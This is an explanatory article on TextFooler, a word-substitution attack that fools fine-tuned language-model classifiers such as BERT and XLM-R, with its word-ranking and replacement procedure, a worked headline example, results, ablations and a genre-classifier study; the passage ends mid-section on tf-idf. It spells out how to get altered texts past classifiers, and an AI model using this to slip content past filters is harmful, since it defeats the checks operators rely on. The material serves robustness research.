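# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: TextFooler and its effect on genre and topic classification

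## Text classifiers, genre, topic and adversarial examples

A word-substitution attack swaps words in a text for similar ones until a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, changes its prediction. If the attack works as intended, a person would still put the altered text in the same class as the original. Researchers use these attacks to measure how much a classifier relies on particular words, but someone could also use one to get a fraudulent message past a filter. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) proposed TextFooler, an attack that ranks the words of a text by how much the classifier depends on them and replaces the most important first.

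### Labels and scores

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. AG's News, a collection of English news items that Jin and colleagues used, has four: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The classifier computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. The scores are positive and add up to 1, but a label with a score of 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten. People still tend to read the scores as probabilities and call the highest one the classifier's confidence.

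The main target classifiers (the models under attack) in this literature are fine-tuned transformers. A transformer is a neural network that turns each word or word fragment of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, that depends on the surrounding words as well. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained such a network in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. The network receives text from books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, with some of the word fragments masked, and training adjusts its parameters until it predicts the missing fragments well from the words on both sides. (A second pretraining task is to predict whether one passage follows another.)

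The second stage is fine-tuning. Developers take the pretrained network, add one output layer for the task at hand, and continue training on labelled examples, adjusting all the parameters and not only the new ones. The output layer is small. BERT condenses the whole text into a single vector C, which in the smaller of its two versions has 768 numbers, and the new layer holds one row of 768 weights, W_k, for each label k. The score for label k is then

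score(k) = exp(C · W_k) / Σ_j exp(C · W_j),

a formula known as the softmax. For the four labels of AG's News that means 3,072 new weights on top of some 110 million pretrained parameters. Fine-tuning is cheap for the same reason: Devlin and colleagues put it at an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips for any of their tasks.

BERT was pretrained on English text. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, applied the masked-word method to more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages to train XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), a single network that handles all of them. The languages share a vocabulary of 250,000 word fragments, and the input doesn't mark which language it is in. A developer can therefore fine-tune the model on labelled texts in one language and use it in another. When fine-tuned only on English to judge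 whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R averaged 80.9% accuracy on a test in 15 languages, 14.6 percentage points above the multilingual version of BERT. However, adding languages to a model of fixed size can lower its accuracy because they share its limited capacity. In one of the paper's comparisons, average accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7% as the number of pretraining languages rose from 7 to 100.

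Large language models can now classify texts from a written instruction, without fine-tuning, but they have not made smaller fine-tuned models obsolete. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine large language models with fine-tuned models on sentiment, topic and genre. GPT-5 had the best average rank and the fine-tuned models came third, but the fine-tuned models beat most of the large ones on topic and genre. They were also far faster, which makes them the better choice for labelling very large collections. On parliamentary speeches, the fine-tuned classifier needed 0.02 seconds per text and GPT-5 needed 5.5. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) used a fine-tuned XLM-R to label every document in its single-language text by genre.

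### Topic and genre

The topic of a text is what it is about. Its genre is what it is for: to report, to instruct, to sell, to lay down the law. Take two invented openings:

- "The hurricane came ashore on Tuesday night and cut off power to 40,000 homes."
- "What should I do if a hurricane is coming? Fill the bath with water and keep away from the windows."

A news report and a page of instructions that are both about hurricanes should get the same label from a topic classifier but different labels from a genre classifier.

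*Automatic Detection of Text Genre*, by Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze, gives an early definition of genre as a recognised class of texts that share a communicative purpose, where the purpose is connected to some formal cues and the class is open to new members. Editorials are a genre under this definition. Persuasive texts as a whole are not, because sermons and advertisements have no form in common, and John Donne's sermons are not, because there will be no more of them. The paper's classifiers used cues of surface style, such as counts of question marks, terms of address like "Mr." and variation in sentence length.

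Keywords are a strong clue to a text's topic, since a text full of "goalkeeper" and "penalty" is very probably about football. They are a poor guide to genre, but a classifier can still learn to rely on them. *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles* (2022) gives an example from earlier work on web genres. If most of the training texts about hurricanes happen to be lists of frequently asked questions, the classifier learns to treat the word "hurricane" as evidence for that genre. It could then mislabel a text about hurricanes that belongs to another genre. With this bias in mind, Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) used TextFooler to attack a genre classifier built on XLM-R in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*.

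Larger models are also sensitive to topic when they classify genre. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two genres after showing it five labelled examples. When the examples shared the topic of the test texts, it chose correctly 90.4% of the time. When they came from other topics, accuracy dropped to 68.8%. Telling the model to judge by style and purpose and to ignore the topic raised accuracy to 76.0%, which suggests that it had been relying partly on topic words.

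### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples became prominent through work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" of a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, they also coined the term, although researchers had been studying how to evade spam filters since at least 2004. For text, an adversarial example is an altered text that the classifier mislabels, although its correct label should be unchanged.

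Changes to an image can be imperceptible, because an attacker can alter thousands of pixels by amounts too small for the eye to see. In text, the smallest possible change is a different word, which any reader who compares the two versions will notice. One word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) made both points in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, then attacked a sentiment classifier by replacing words. In one film review, they changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", "kids" to "youngsters", and a few other words. A reader would still take the review as negative, but the classifier went from calling it negative with 78.0% confidence to calling it positive with 59.8%.

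So for text the requirement has to be something other than invisibility. Jin and colleagues wrote it as two conditions on the altered text X′ of an original X:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where F is the classifier's predicted label, Sim a measure of how similar two texts are, and ε a minimum that the attacker sets. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, generalised the second condition into a list of constraints, tests that the altered text must pass. It may have to keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original letter by letter, or avoid arousing a reader's suspicion. Which of these apply depends on the purpose of the attack. So does the first condition, in that an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label as success and a targeted one aims at a particular label.

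Substitutions that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve its correct label, but Morris and colleagues gave an exception that matters for genre. If the task is to distinguish modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may well change the correct label. The same can happen wherever a label depends on style, and the altered text is then not an adversarial example.

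### Measuring similarity between words

An attack program needs a stock of candidates, words it can propose as replacements, and it usually finds them with word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word, which a program computes from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words with similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

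cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, so sentences can be compared in the same way.

Ordinary embeddings have a serious flaw for an attacker because they place opposites close together. Words such as "expensive" and "cheap" describe the same things, so they occur in nearly the same contexts and have similar vectors. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) listed the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, and found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among them. An attacker who drew substitutes from this list could turn a complaint about prices into a compliment and then wrongly count the changed prediction as the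 classifier's mistake.

Their remedy was to adjust the finished vectors with the help of dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. Counter-fitting, as they named it, takes the distance between two words to be d = 1 − cos(u, v) and minimises a sum of three penalties:

1. For each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
2. For each pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls them together.
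3. For each pair of words that were neighbours at the start, any increase in their distance, so that the vectors keep most of what they had captured from the original text.

The procedure used about 12,800 antonym pairs and 31,800 synonym pairs and ran in under two minutes on a laptop. It changed the neighbours of "expensive" to "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

Counter-fitting removes the antonyms, but the neighbours of "expensive" include "afford", a verb that cannot replace it. The new neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC", which are related words but not synonyms. Each word also has a single vector, whatever its sense in a given sentence. Counter-fitted embeddings are still a much better source of candidates than ordinary ones, and both Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used them, but an attack needs further constraints to filter out unsuitable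 words.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker picks words depends on how much of the target classifier they can see. In what NIST calls the white-box setting, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can directly compute how sensitive the scores are to each part of the input, which makes the important words easy to find. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, so it matters a great deal whether the classifier returns scores or only a label.

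TextFooler needs the classifier's scores, which a large language model that replies only with a label would not supply. Suppose that deleting one word from a football report lowers the score for Sports from 0.96 to 0.71, but the predicted label is still Sports. An attacker who sees the scores learns that this word matters and can try replacing it next, while one who sees only the label learns almost nothing.

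NIST calls these settings score-based and decision-based, while recent papers on text, including *PivotAttack* (2026) and *SEP-Attack* (2026), use the terms soft-label and hard-label.

### Counting successes

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 news items from the AG's News test set. BERT classified 942 of them correctly before the attack, an original accuracy of 94.2%, and 125 after it, an after-attack accuracy of 12.5%.

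After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right once the attack has run: 125/1,000, or 12.5%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. The 58 items that BERT got wrong from the start needed no attack, so the calculation is (942 − 125)/942 = 817/942, or 86.7%. The two figures are linked by

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

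and it is easy to be misled by the first of them alone. Against a poor classifier with an original accuracy of 60%, an attack with the same success rate would leave an after-attack accuracy of 8%, which looks like a stronger attack and is not. Both figures also take it for granted that each altered text still deserves its old label, which Morris and colleagues disputed.

The perturbed-word rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. For BERT on AG's News it averaged 22.0%, or roughly nine words in an item of average length (43 words). On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 215 words, the rate was only 6.1%, but that is still about 13 words in an average review.

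## TextFooler against BERT

After ranking the words of a text, TextFooler replaces them one at a time, in that order, until the predicted label changes or no words are left.

An attacker can't try every combination of replacements. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered versions of a text as (T + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of words and T is the number of possible replacements for each. For an average AG's News item of 43 words, with 50 replacements per word, that is more than 10^73. TextFooler decides at the start what order to take the words in and deals with each word only once, so it tries at most about W × T versions, or a little over 2,000 for the same item.

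### Ranking the words

To measure how much the classifier depends on a word, TextFooler deletes the word and looks at what happens to the scores. Write Y for the label that the classifier gives the original text X, F_Y(X) for the score of that label, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the predicted label is still Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the fall in its score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

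If the deletion flips the prediction to some other label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

When there are only two labels, one score rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so the extra term doubles a word's importance if deleting it flips the prediction. Suppose the original score is 0.90. A word whose deletion lowers it to 0.51 has an importance of 0.39, while one whose deletion lowers it to 0.49 has an importance of 0.82. Words whose deletion alone flips the prediction therefore rank first. Importance is negative if deleting the word makes the classifier more confident of its original answer.

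After ranking the words, TextFooler drops stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar. This also protects the meaning to some extent. The stop-word list in the published code, which the software library TextAttack also uses, includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing those words.

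Another way to test a word's importance is to replace it with a marker for an unknown word instead of deleting it. *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper by Jin, Jin and colleagues, did this, and the published code does much the same. When a user asked about the mismatch between the paper and the code on GitHub, where the code is hosted, the reply was that tests of both methods had shown no obvious difference. Experiments by Yoo and colleagues support this. When they attacked BERT on Yelp reviews under three sets of constraints, the two methods' success rates never differed by more than one percentage point.

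### Choosing a replacement

TextFooler then takes the highest-ranked word and looks for a replacement as follows.

1. It collects up to 50 candidates, the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and requires each to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. (The released code is looser than the paper here.)
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, according to an automatic tagger.
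3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the USE vectors of the text before and after. If their cosine similarity is not above a minimum ε, the candidate drops out.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the predicted label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it picks the candidate that gives the original label the lowest score, keeps that replacement, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. It leaves a word alone if no candidate lowers the score.

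Jin and colleagues chose 50 neighbours and a threshold of 0.7 by trial. A longer list or a lower threshold would give the attack more candidate words, but the altered texts would be further from the originals.

The embeddings measure similarity between isolated words well. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, Mrkšić and colleagues reported that counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.69 to 0.74. The average individual rater reached 0.78. But SimLex-999 doesn't test whether one word can replace another in a particular sentence, so the attack needs the second and third steps.

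The third step also has a weakness. It relies on USE, which *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018) presented as a general aid for language tasks with little labelled data, not as a specialised test of whether two sentences mean the same. It is also unclear which texts the attack compares. The TextFooler paper's prose describes a comparison with the original text, but its pseudocode compares each new version with the current one, which already contains the earlier replacements. If the attack follows the pseudocode, several small losses of meaning can each pass the check and add up to a large one.

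### A worked example

Take the invented headline "Club sells striker to repay stadium loan" and a classifier with the four labels of AG's News. All the scores, candidates and similarities below are illustrative. Suppose that the classifier gives the headline 0.70 for Sports, 0.25 for Business, 0.03 for World and 0.02 for Science/Technology. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, with these results for three of them:

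| Deleted word | Sports | Business | Prediction | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striker | 0.33 | 0.62 | Business | (0.70 − 0.33) + (0.62 − 0.25) = 0.74 |
| club | 0.51 | 0.43 | Sports | 0.70 − 0.51 = 0.19 |
| stadium | 0.58 | 0.37 | Sports | 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12 |

Deleting "striker" flips the prediction, so its importance comes from the second formula. Deleting "loan" would presumably raise the score for Sports and so put the word near the bottom of the ranking. TextFooler filters out "to" because it is a stop word.

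TextFooler starts with "striker". Say the embeddings offer "forward", "attacker", "protester" and "striking". The part-of-speech check removes "striking". "Protester" is on the list because a striker can also be a worker on strike, but "Club sells protester to repay stadium loan" has a similarity of only 0.71 to the original, and the minimum in this example is 0.80. That leaves two candidates. With "forward" the score for Sports falls to 0.64, and with "attacker" it falls to 0.55. The prediction is Sports in both cases, so TextFooler keeps "attacker", which did more damage, and moves on to "club". Three candidates pass the checks:

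| Candidate for "club" | Sports | Business | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| team | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| association | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| society | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

"Association" and "society" both change the prediction to Business. "Society" lowers the Sports score more, but TextFooler chooses by similarity among substitutes that change the label, so it picks "association". The result is "Association sells attacker to repay stadium loan", and the attack stops without replacing "stadium".

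The attack changed two words out of seven, a perturbed-word rate of 28.6%. It queried the classifier 13 times: once for the original headline, seven times for the deletions, twice for the versions with "forward" and "attacker", and three times for the last table. The part-of-speech and USE checks don't query the classifier. Most readers would probably still file the headline under sport, but they would find it odd, and some might wonder what kind of association it was about.

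TextFooler can change a BERT classifier's prediction by replacing a single word. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the software library, gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

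### Results

Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 random test texts from each of their datasets. The classification datasets were AG's News, IMDB (film reviews), MR (single sentences from film reviews), Yelp (customer reviews) and a collection of real and fake news articles.

They trained three classifiers on each dataset. The first is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in windows of three to five consecutive words. The second is an LSTM, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary of the words so far. Both start from GloVe embeddings. The third is the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for the task. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, with the perturbed-word rate in brackets (all in per cent).

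| Dataset | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
| IMDB | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Yelp | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| AG's News | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
| Fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

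(The running text of the paper has BERT falling from 95.6% to 6.8% on Yelp. Those figures are left over from the *TextFool* draft.)

BERT was the hardest target on every dataset. It kept more of its accuracy than the other classifiers, and the attack had to change more words. The figures imply that the attack still succeeded against BERT at rates ranging from 80% on fake news to 93% on Yelp. All three classifiers held up best on fake news, because TextFooler could easily make them label a real article as fake but seldom a fake article as real.

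Jin and colleagues also attacked classifiers for textual entailment, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. On the two versions of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it fell from 85.1% to 9.6% and from 82.1% to 8.3%. The attack changed 18.5% of the words on SNLI, or one or two words in a sentence of average length (eight words).

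Longer texts cost more queries. These are the averages for BERT on the five classification datasets:

| Dataset | Words per text | Queries | Queries per word | USE similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 166 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| AG's News | 43 | 357 | 8.3 | 0.57 |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 5.4 | 0.74 |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 5.3 | 0.86 |
| Fake news | 885 | 4,403 | 5.0 | 0.76 |

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to text length, though somewhat more slowly. The attack uses one query per word to rank the words, but it tests replacements only until the label changes, and in a long text the label usually changes after a small share of the words has been replaced. Even so, an attacker disguising one long article would have to send the classifier thousands of near-identical texts, which its operator might well notice.

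AG's News has the lowest average USE similarity, at 0.57, and the highest perturbed-word rate. Across the classification tasks, Jin and colleagues found that the perturbed-word rate explained 94% of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.94). They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It could equally mean that average USE similarity provides little information about meaning beyond a count of the changed words.

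The main result held up when Morris, Lifland and colleagues rebuilt TextFooler for their library and ran it against their own BERT classifiers. The attack succeeded on 79.5% of AG's News items, compared with 86.7% in the original paper, and on 88.7% of MR items, compared with 86.7%.

### TextFooler and other attacks

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the published results of earlier attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which evolves a population of altered texts through repeated random changes and selection, succeeded 97.0% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

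Yoo and colleagues objected that the two attacks had worked under different constraints. TextFooler filters its candidates with USE and the older attack with a language model, so a higher success rate could come from a better search or from looser constraints. They tested both search methods under the same constraints, with every similarity threshold set to a strict 0.9. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, the evolutionary search had a success rate of 37.6% and TextFooler's search 33.7%. However, the evolutionary search made 5,098 queries per successful attack, compared with 189 for TextFooler's. This suggests that TextFooler improved on its predecessor mainly by needing fewer queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend TextFooler's kind of search for long texts or when time is short.

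*destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, lists TextFooler as one of two word-substitution methods that have become standard baselines. TextFooler is no longer the most effective attack, at least outside ordinary prose. In *WADBERT* (2026), which tested a classifier that detects malicious web requests, it had the lowest success rate of the five attacks. The paper attributes this to TextFooler's use of a word's nearest neighbours, which yields less effective substitutes than the other attacks find, most of which use a language model to suggest words that fit the context.

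### How much the ranking contributes

To test whether the ranking is necessary, Jin and colleagues made the attack pick words at random, keeping the rest of the procedure and the share of changed words the same. BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News, from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. On AG's News, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 14%.

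This is good evidence that BERT's predictions hang on a minority of the words. It is weaker evidence that an attack needs the ranking to succeed, because an attacker who happens to pick an unhelpful word isn't obliged to stop at 22% of the text. Yoo and colleagues let both versions carry on through all the words if necessary, and most of the difference disappeared. On Yelp reviews, with BERT as the target, the success rates were:

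| Source of candidates | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 33.7% | 29.9% |
| WordNet (a database of English synonyms) | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| HowNet (a database that breaks words down into units of meaning) | 91.9% | 72.3% |

The order made little difference except with HowNet. On MR, with candidates from the embeddings, random order did slightly better, at 17.6% against 17.0%.

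With strict constraints, part of the reason is that few substitutes are available. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found that the average word in the counter-fitted embeddings had 0.72 neighbours at a minimum similarity of 0.9. An attack with so few options can try nearly all of them in any order. They then removed the constraints and attacked BERT on MR again. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of the texts with ranked order and 99.6% with random order, but it changed 16.4% of the words with ranked order and 20.2% with random order.

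So the ranking mainly reduces the number of words that the attack has to change. This is useful because each extra replacement can damage the meaning or the grammar. But the ranking also requires more queries. In the Yelp test with counter-fitted embeddings, the ranked attack made 189 queries per success and the random one made 61, largely because the ranked attack queries the model once for every word before replacing any.

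Another limitation of the ranking is that it measures the effect of deleting a word, while the attacker will replace it, and even the best available substitute may have little effect. In a football report, the name of a famous club might be the most important word and have no synonym. Yoo and colleagues tested a ranking that weighs each word's importance by how far its best substitute would move the score. On MR, with candidates from HowNet, this raised the success rate against BERT from 53.6% to 73.6%, but the number of queries rose from 59 to 205.

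### How much the similarity check contributes

Jin and colleagues also ran the attack without the USE check, which made BERT easier to fool. On MR, after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack changed fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%) and needed fewer queries (131 instead of 166). Average similarity to the original fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On IMDB, after-attack accuracy fell from 13.6% to 11.2% and similarity from 0.86 to 0.82.

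Two of their examples illustrate what the check keeps out. One reviewer called a film "like a south of the border melrose place". TextFooler replaced "place" with "mise" when the check was off and with "spot" when it was on. In a sentence about animated faces that are "very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "diction" when the check was off and with "affective" when it was on, though with the check on it also changed "faces" to "face" and left the verb plural.

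In both cases the check led to a better word, though still not a good one. *Melrose Place* is an American television series, and "melrose spot" no longer refers to it.

The semantic similarity check does very little for short texts. On SNLI, removing it only changed after-attack accuracy from 4.0% to 3.6% and similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which they consider less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences under about 20 words. If they are right, the check is weakest on the texts whose meaning a single replacement is most likely to change.

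### Do the altered texts fool other classifiers?

An attacker who can't query a classifier might alter texts to fool a different one and hope that they fool both. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving each classifier the texts that had fooled the other two. On IMDB, the altered reviews seldom fooled a second classifier. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, close to its ordinary accuracy of 90.9%, and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, and the LSTM 85.1%.

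Altered texts transferred better on SNLI, where the other two targets were InferSent and ESIM, entailment classifiers that predate BERT. BERT correctly classified 67.7% of the texts that had fooled InferSent and 59.3% of those that had fooled ESIM. Length may be one reason for the difference between the datasets. An altered film review, if long, still contains many clues to the reviewer's opinion that a classifier relying on different words can use, while an altered eight-word sentence contains few. Some of the altered SNLI sentences may also have changed in meaning, in which case any good classifier would no longer give the original label.

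Jin and colleagues concluded that texts made to fool the most accurate classifier, BERT, transfer best to other models. Their figures don't support this very well. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT but only 74.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM, so the LSTM reviews transferred better. Likewise, InferSent was 58.2% accurate on texts made against BERT and 49.4% accurate on those made against ESIM. Only the results for ESIM as the target clearly fit the claim.

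For most purposes, TextFooler needs access to the classifier it is trying to fool. The IMDB results also suggest that its successes there depend more on which words each classifier has learned to rely on than on any real change in the reviews' sentiment.

### What human judges thought

Jin and colleagues used human judges to check whether the altered texts still deserved their original labels. The judges saw 100 altered sentences from MR, made to fool the LSTM, and 100 from SNLI, made to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each of three tasks. The tasks were to rate the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences from 1 to 5, to label the sentences in that mix, and to judge whether each altered sentence was similar in meaning to its original, with "similar" scored as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0.

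| | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered sentences (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Agreement between labels for original and altered sentences | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity in meaning (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

On these figures, most of the altered sentences are genuine adversarial examples. Some are not, since the labels differed for 8% of the MR sentences and 15% of the SNLI ones. Part of that may be ordinary disagreement, because people don't always give the same sentence the same label, and SNLI's three-way choice is harder than MR's choice between positive and negative.

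The sample was small, and it left out the cases where one would expect the most damage. The judges saw no altered items from AG's News, where TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words to fool BERT, and no sentiment texts altered to fool BERT. The MR sentences came from the attack on the LSTM, which required fewer changes (14.9% of the words, against 16.7% for BERT). The grammar ratings also seem unstable. The *TextFool* draft, which used nearly the same attack, reported grammar scores of only 3.31 for altered MR sentences and 3.91 for altered SNLI sentences. Later studies with more judges were considerably less favourable to TextFooler.

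Jin and colleagues acknowledge three kinds of error in the altered texts. The first comes from words with several senses. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "give evidence of", but not in this sentence. Each word has only one vector, so the neighbours for all its senses end up on one list.

Jin and colleagues also found frequent grammatical errors. For example, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They explain that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, so a noun can replace it and still pass the part-of-speech check. TextAttack's version of the attack deliberately allows nouns and verbs to replace each other, which can cause more errors of this type.

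The last kind depends on the task. If the first sentence of an entailment pair is about a kid in a red hat who is running, "a kid is running" follows from it. If TextFooler changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the kid could be a boy. The correct label is now "neutral", so a classifier that switches to it is right, but TextFooler would count the switch as a success. In a film review, the same replacement would probably not change the correct label.

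## Attacking a genre classifier in English and Russian

Jin and colleagues attacked classifiers of topic, sentiment and entailment, tasks that depend more on individual words than genre classification should. In 2021 Lepekhin and Sharoff reported the first attack on a neural genre classifier, an XLM-R model fine-tuned to recognise ten genres in English and Russian. Their two main attacks were replacing one genre's keywords with another's and running a modified version of TextFooler.

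### The ten genres

The genres come from Sharoff's (2018) *Functional Text Dimensions for annotation of Web corpora*, a scheme designed to cover most web texts with a short list of functions. The table gives typical texts for each genre. The number of Russian training texts comes from *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles*, a follow-up by Lepekhin and Sharoff on the same corpus.

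| Genre | Typical texts | Russian training texts |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | opinion pieces, argumentative blogs | 207 |
| Fiction | novels, myths, film plots | 62 |
| Instruction | tutorials, FAQs, manuals | 59 |
| News | newswire reports | 379 |
| Legal | laws, contracts, terms and conditions | 69 |
| Personal | diary entries, travel blogs | 126 |
| Promotion | adverts | 222 |
| Academic | research papers | 144 |
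| Information | encyclopedia articles, definitions, specifications | 72 |
| Review | reviews of products or experiences | 107 |

These are small numbers for a neural classifier. It has to learn what a manual or a tutorial looks like from 59 examples.

The annotators, master's students in linguistics or translation, answered a question about each function, such as how far the text tries to persuade the reader, rather than picking one label from the list. They answered on a scale of 0 (hardly at all), 0.5, 1 and 2 (strongly). Sharoff measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, values below 0.67 are too low to support conclusions. *Genre Annotation for the Web* (Sharoff, 2021) reports values from 0.78 for promotion to 0.97 for legal texts. The original agreement study has no figures for information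 and reviews, because Sharoff added those two functions late and only one annotator scored each text for them.

A text can score highly on more than one function. In the 2021 version of the corpus, the ten genre counts add up to 1,984 for 1,562 English texts and 2,589 for 1,930 Russian texts, or about 1.3 genres per text. A classifier that returns a single label can capture only one genre per text. If a newspaper column both argues a case and reviews a book, an attack that moves the prediction from Argument to Review counts as a success, even though the new label is also defensible.

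### The corpora and the five-fold procedure

On his website, Sharoff lists 1,686 English texts totalling 2.5 million words and 1,930 Russian texts totalling 2.4 million. Many are random pages from crawls of British and Russian-language websites. The follow-up paper splits the Russian texts into 1,447 for training and 483 for testing.

Lepekhin and Sharoff also tested how well the classifier performs on texts from other sources. Their English test corpus has "natural annotation", which means that a text's source determines its label, so nobody has to read the text to label it. Roussinov and Sharoff later built a corpus the same way for *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023). In that corpus, Amazon customer reviews count as reviews, Wikipedia texts as information, and texts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as instruction. The Russian test texts came from the blogging platform LiveJournal.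 According to the follow-up paper, two people labelled each post and discussed any disagreements. Before any attack, XLM-R classified 74.7% of the English test texts and 76.0% of the Russian ones correctly.

Lepekhin and Sharoff attacked the training texts because they wanted to add the altered versions to the training set afterwards. A neural classifier fits its own training texts very closely, so attacking it on those texts would reveal little about how it treats new ones. They therefore divided the training texts into five parts, fine-tuned a classifier on four of them and attacked it on the texts in the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so that every text was attacked once, using a classifier that had not been trained on it. This left each classifier with a fifth less training data.

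### Swapping keywords between genres

The first attack uses tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard score for how characteristic a word is of one document in a collection. It multiplies the frequency of the word in the document by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word:

tf-idf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × log(N / n_w),

where tf(w, d) is the frequency of the word w in the document d, N is the number of documents and n_w is the number that contain w. Take Shakespeare's 37 plays as the collection, with logarithms to base 10. "Romeo" occurs in only one play, so its factor is log 37, or 1.57. "Forest" occurs in 12 plays and has a factor of 0.49. "Good" occurs in all 37, which makes its factor log 1 = 0, and it can't be a keyword of any play however often the characters use it.

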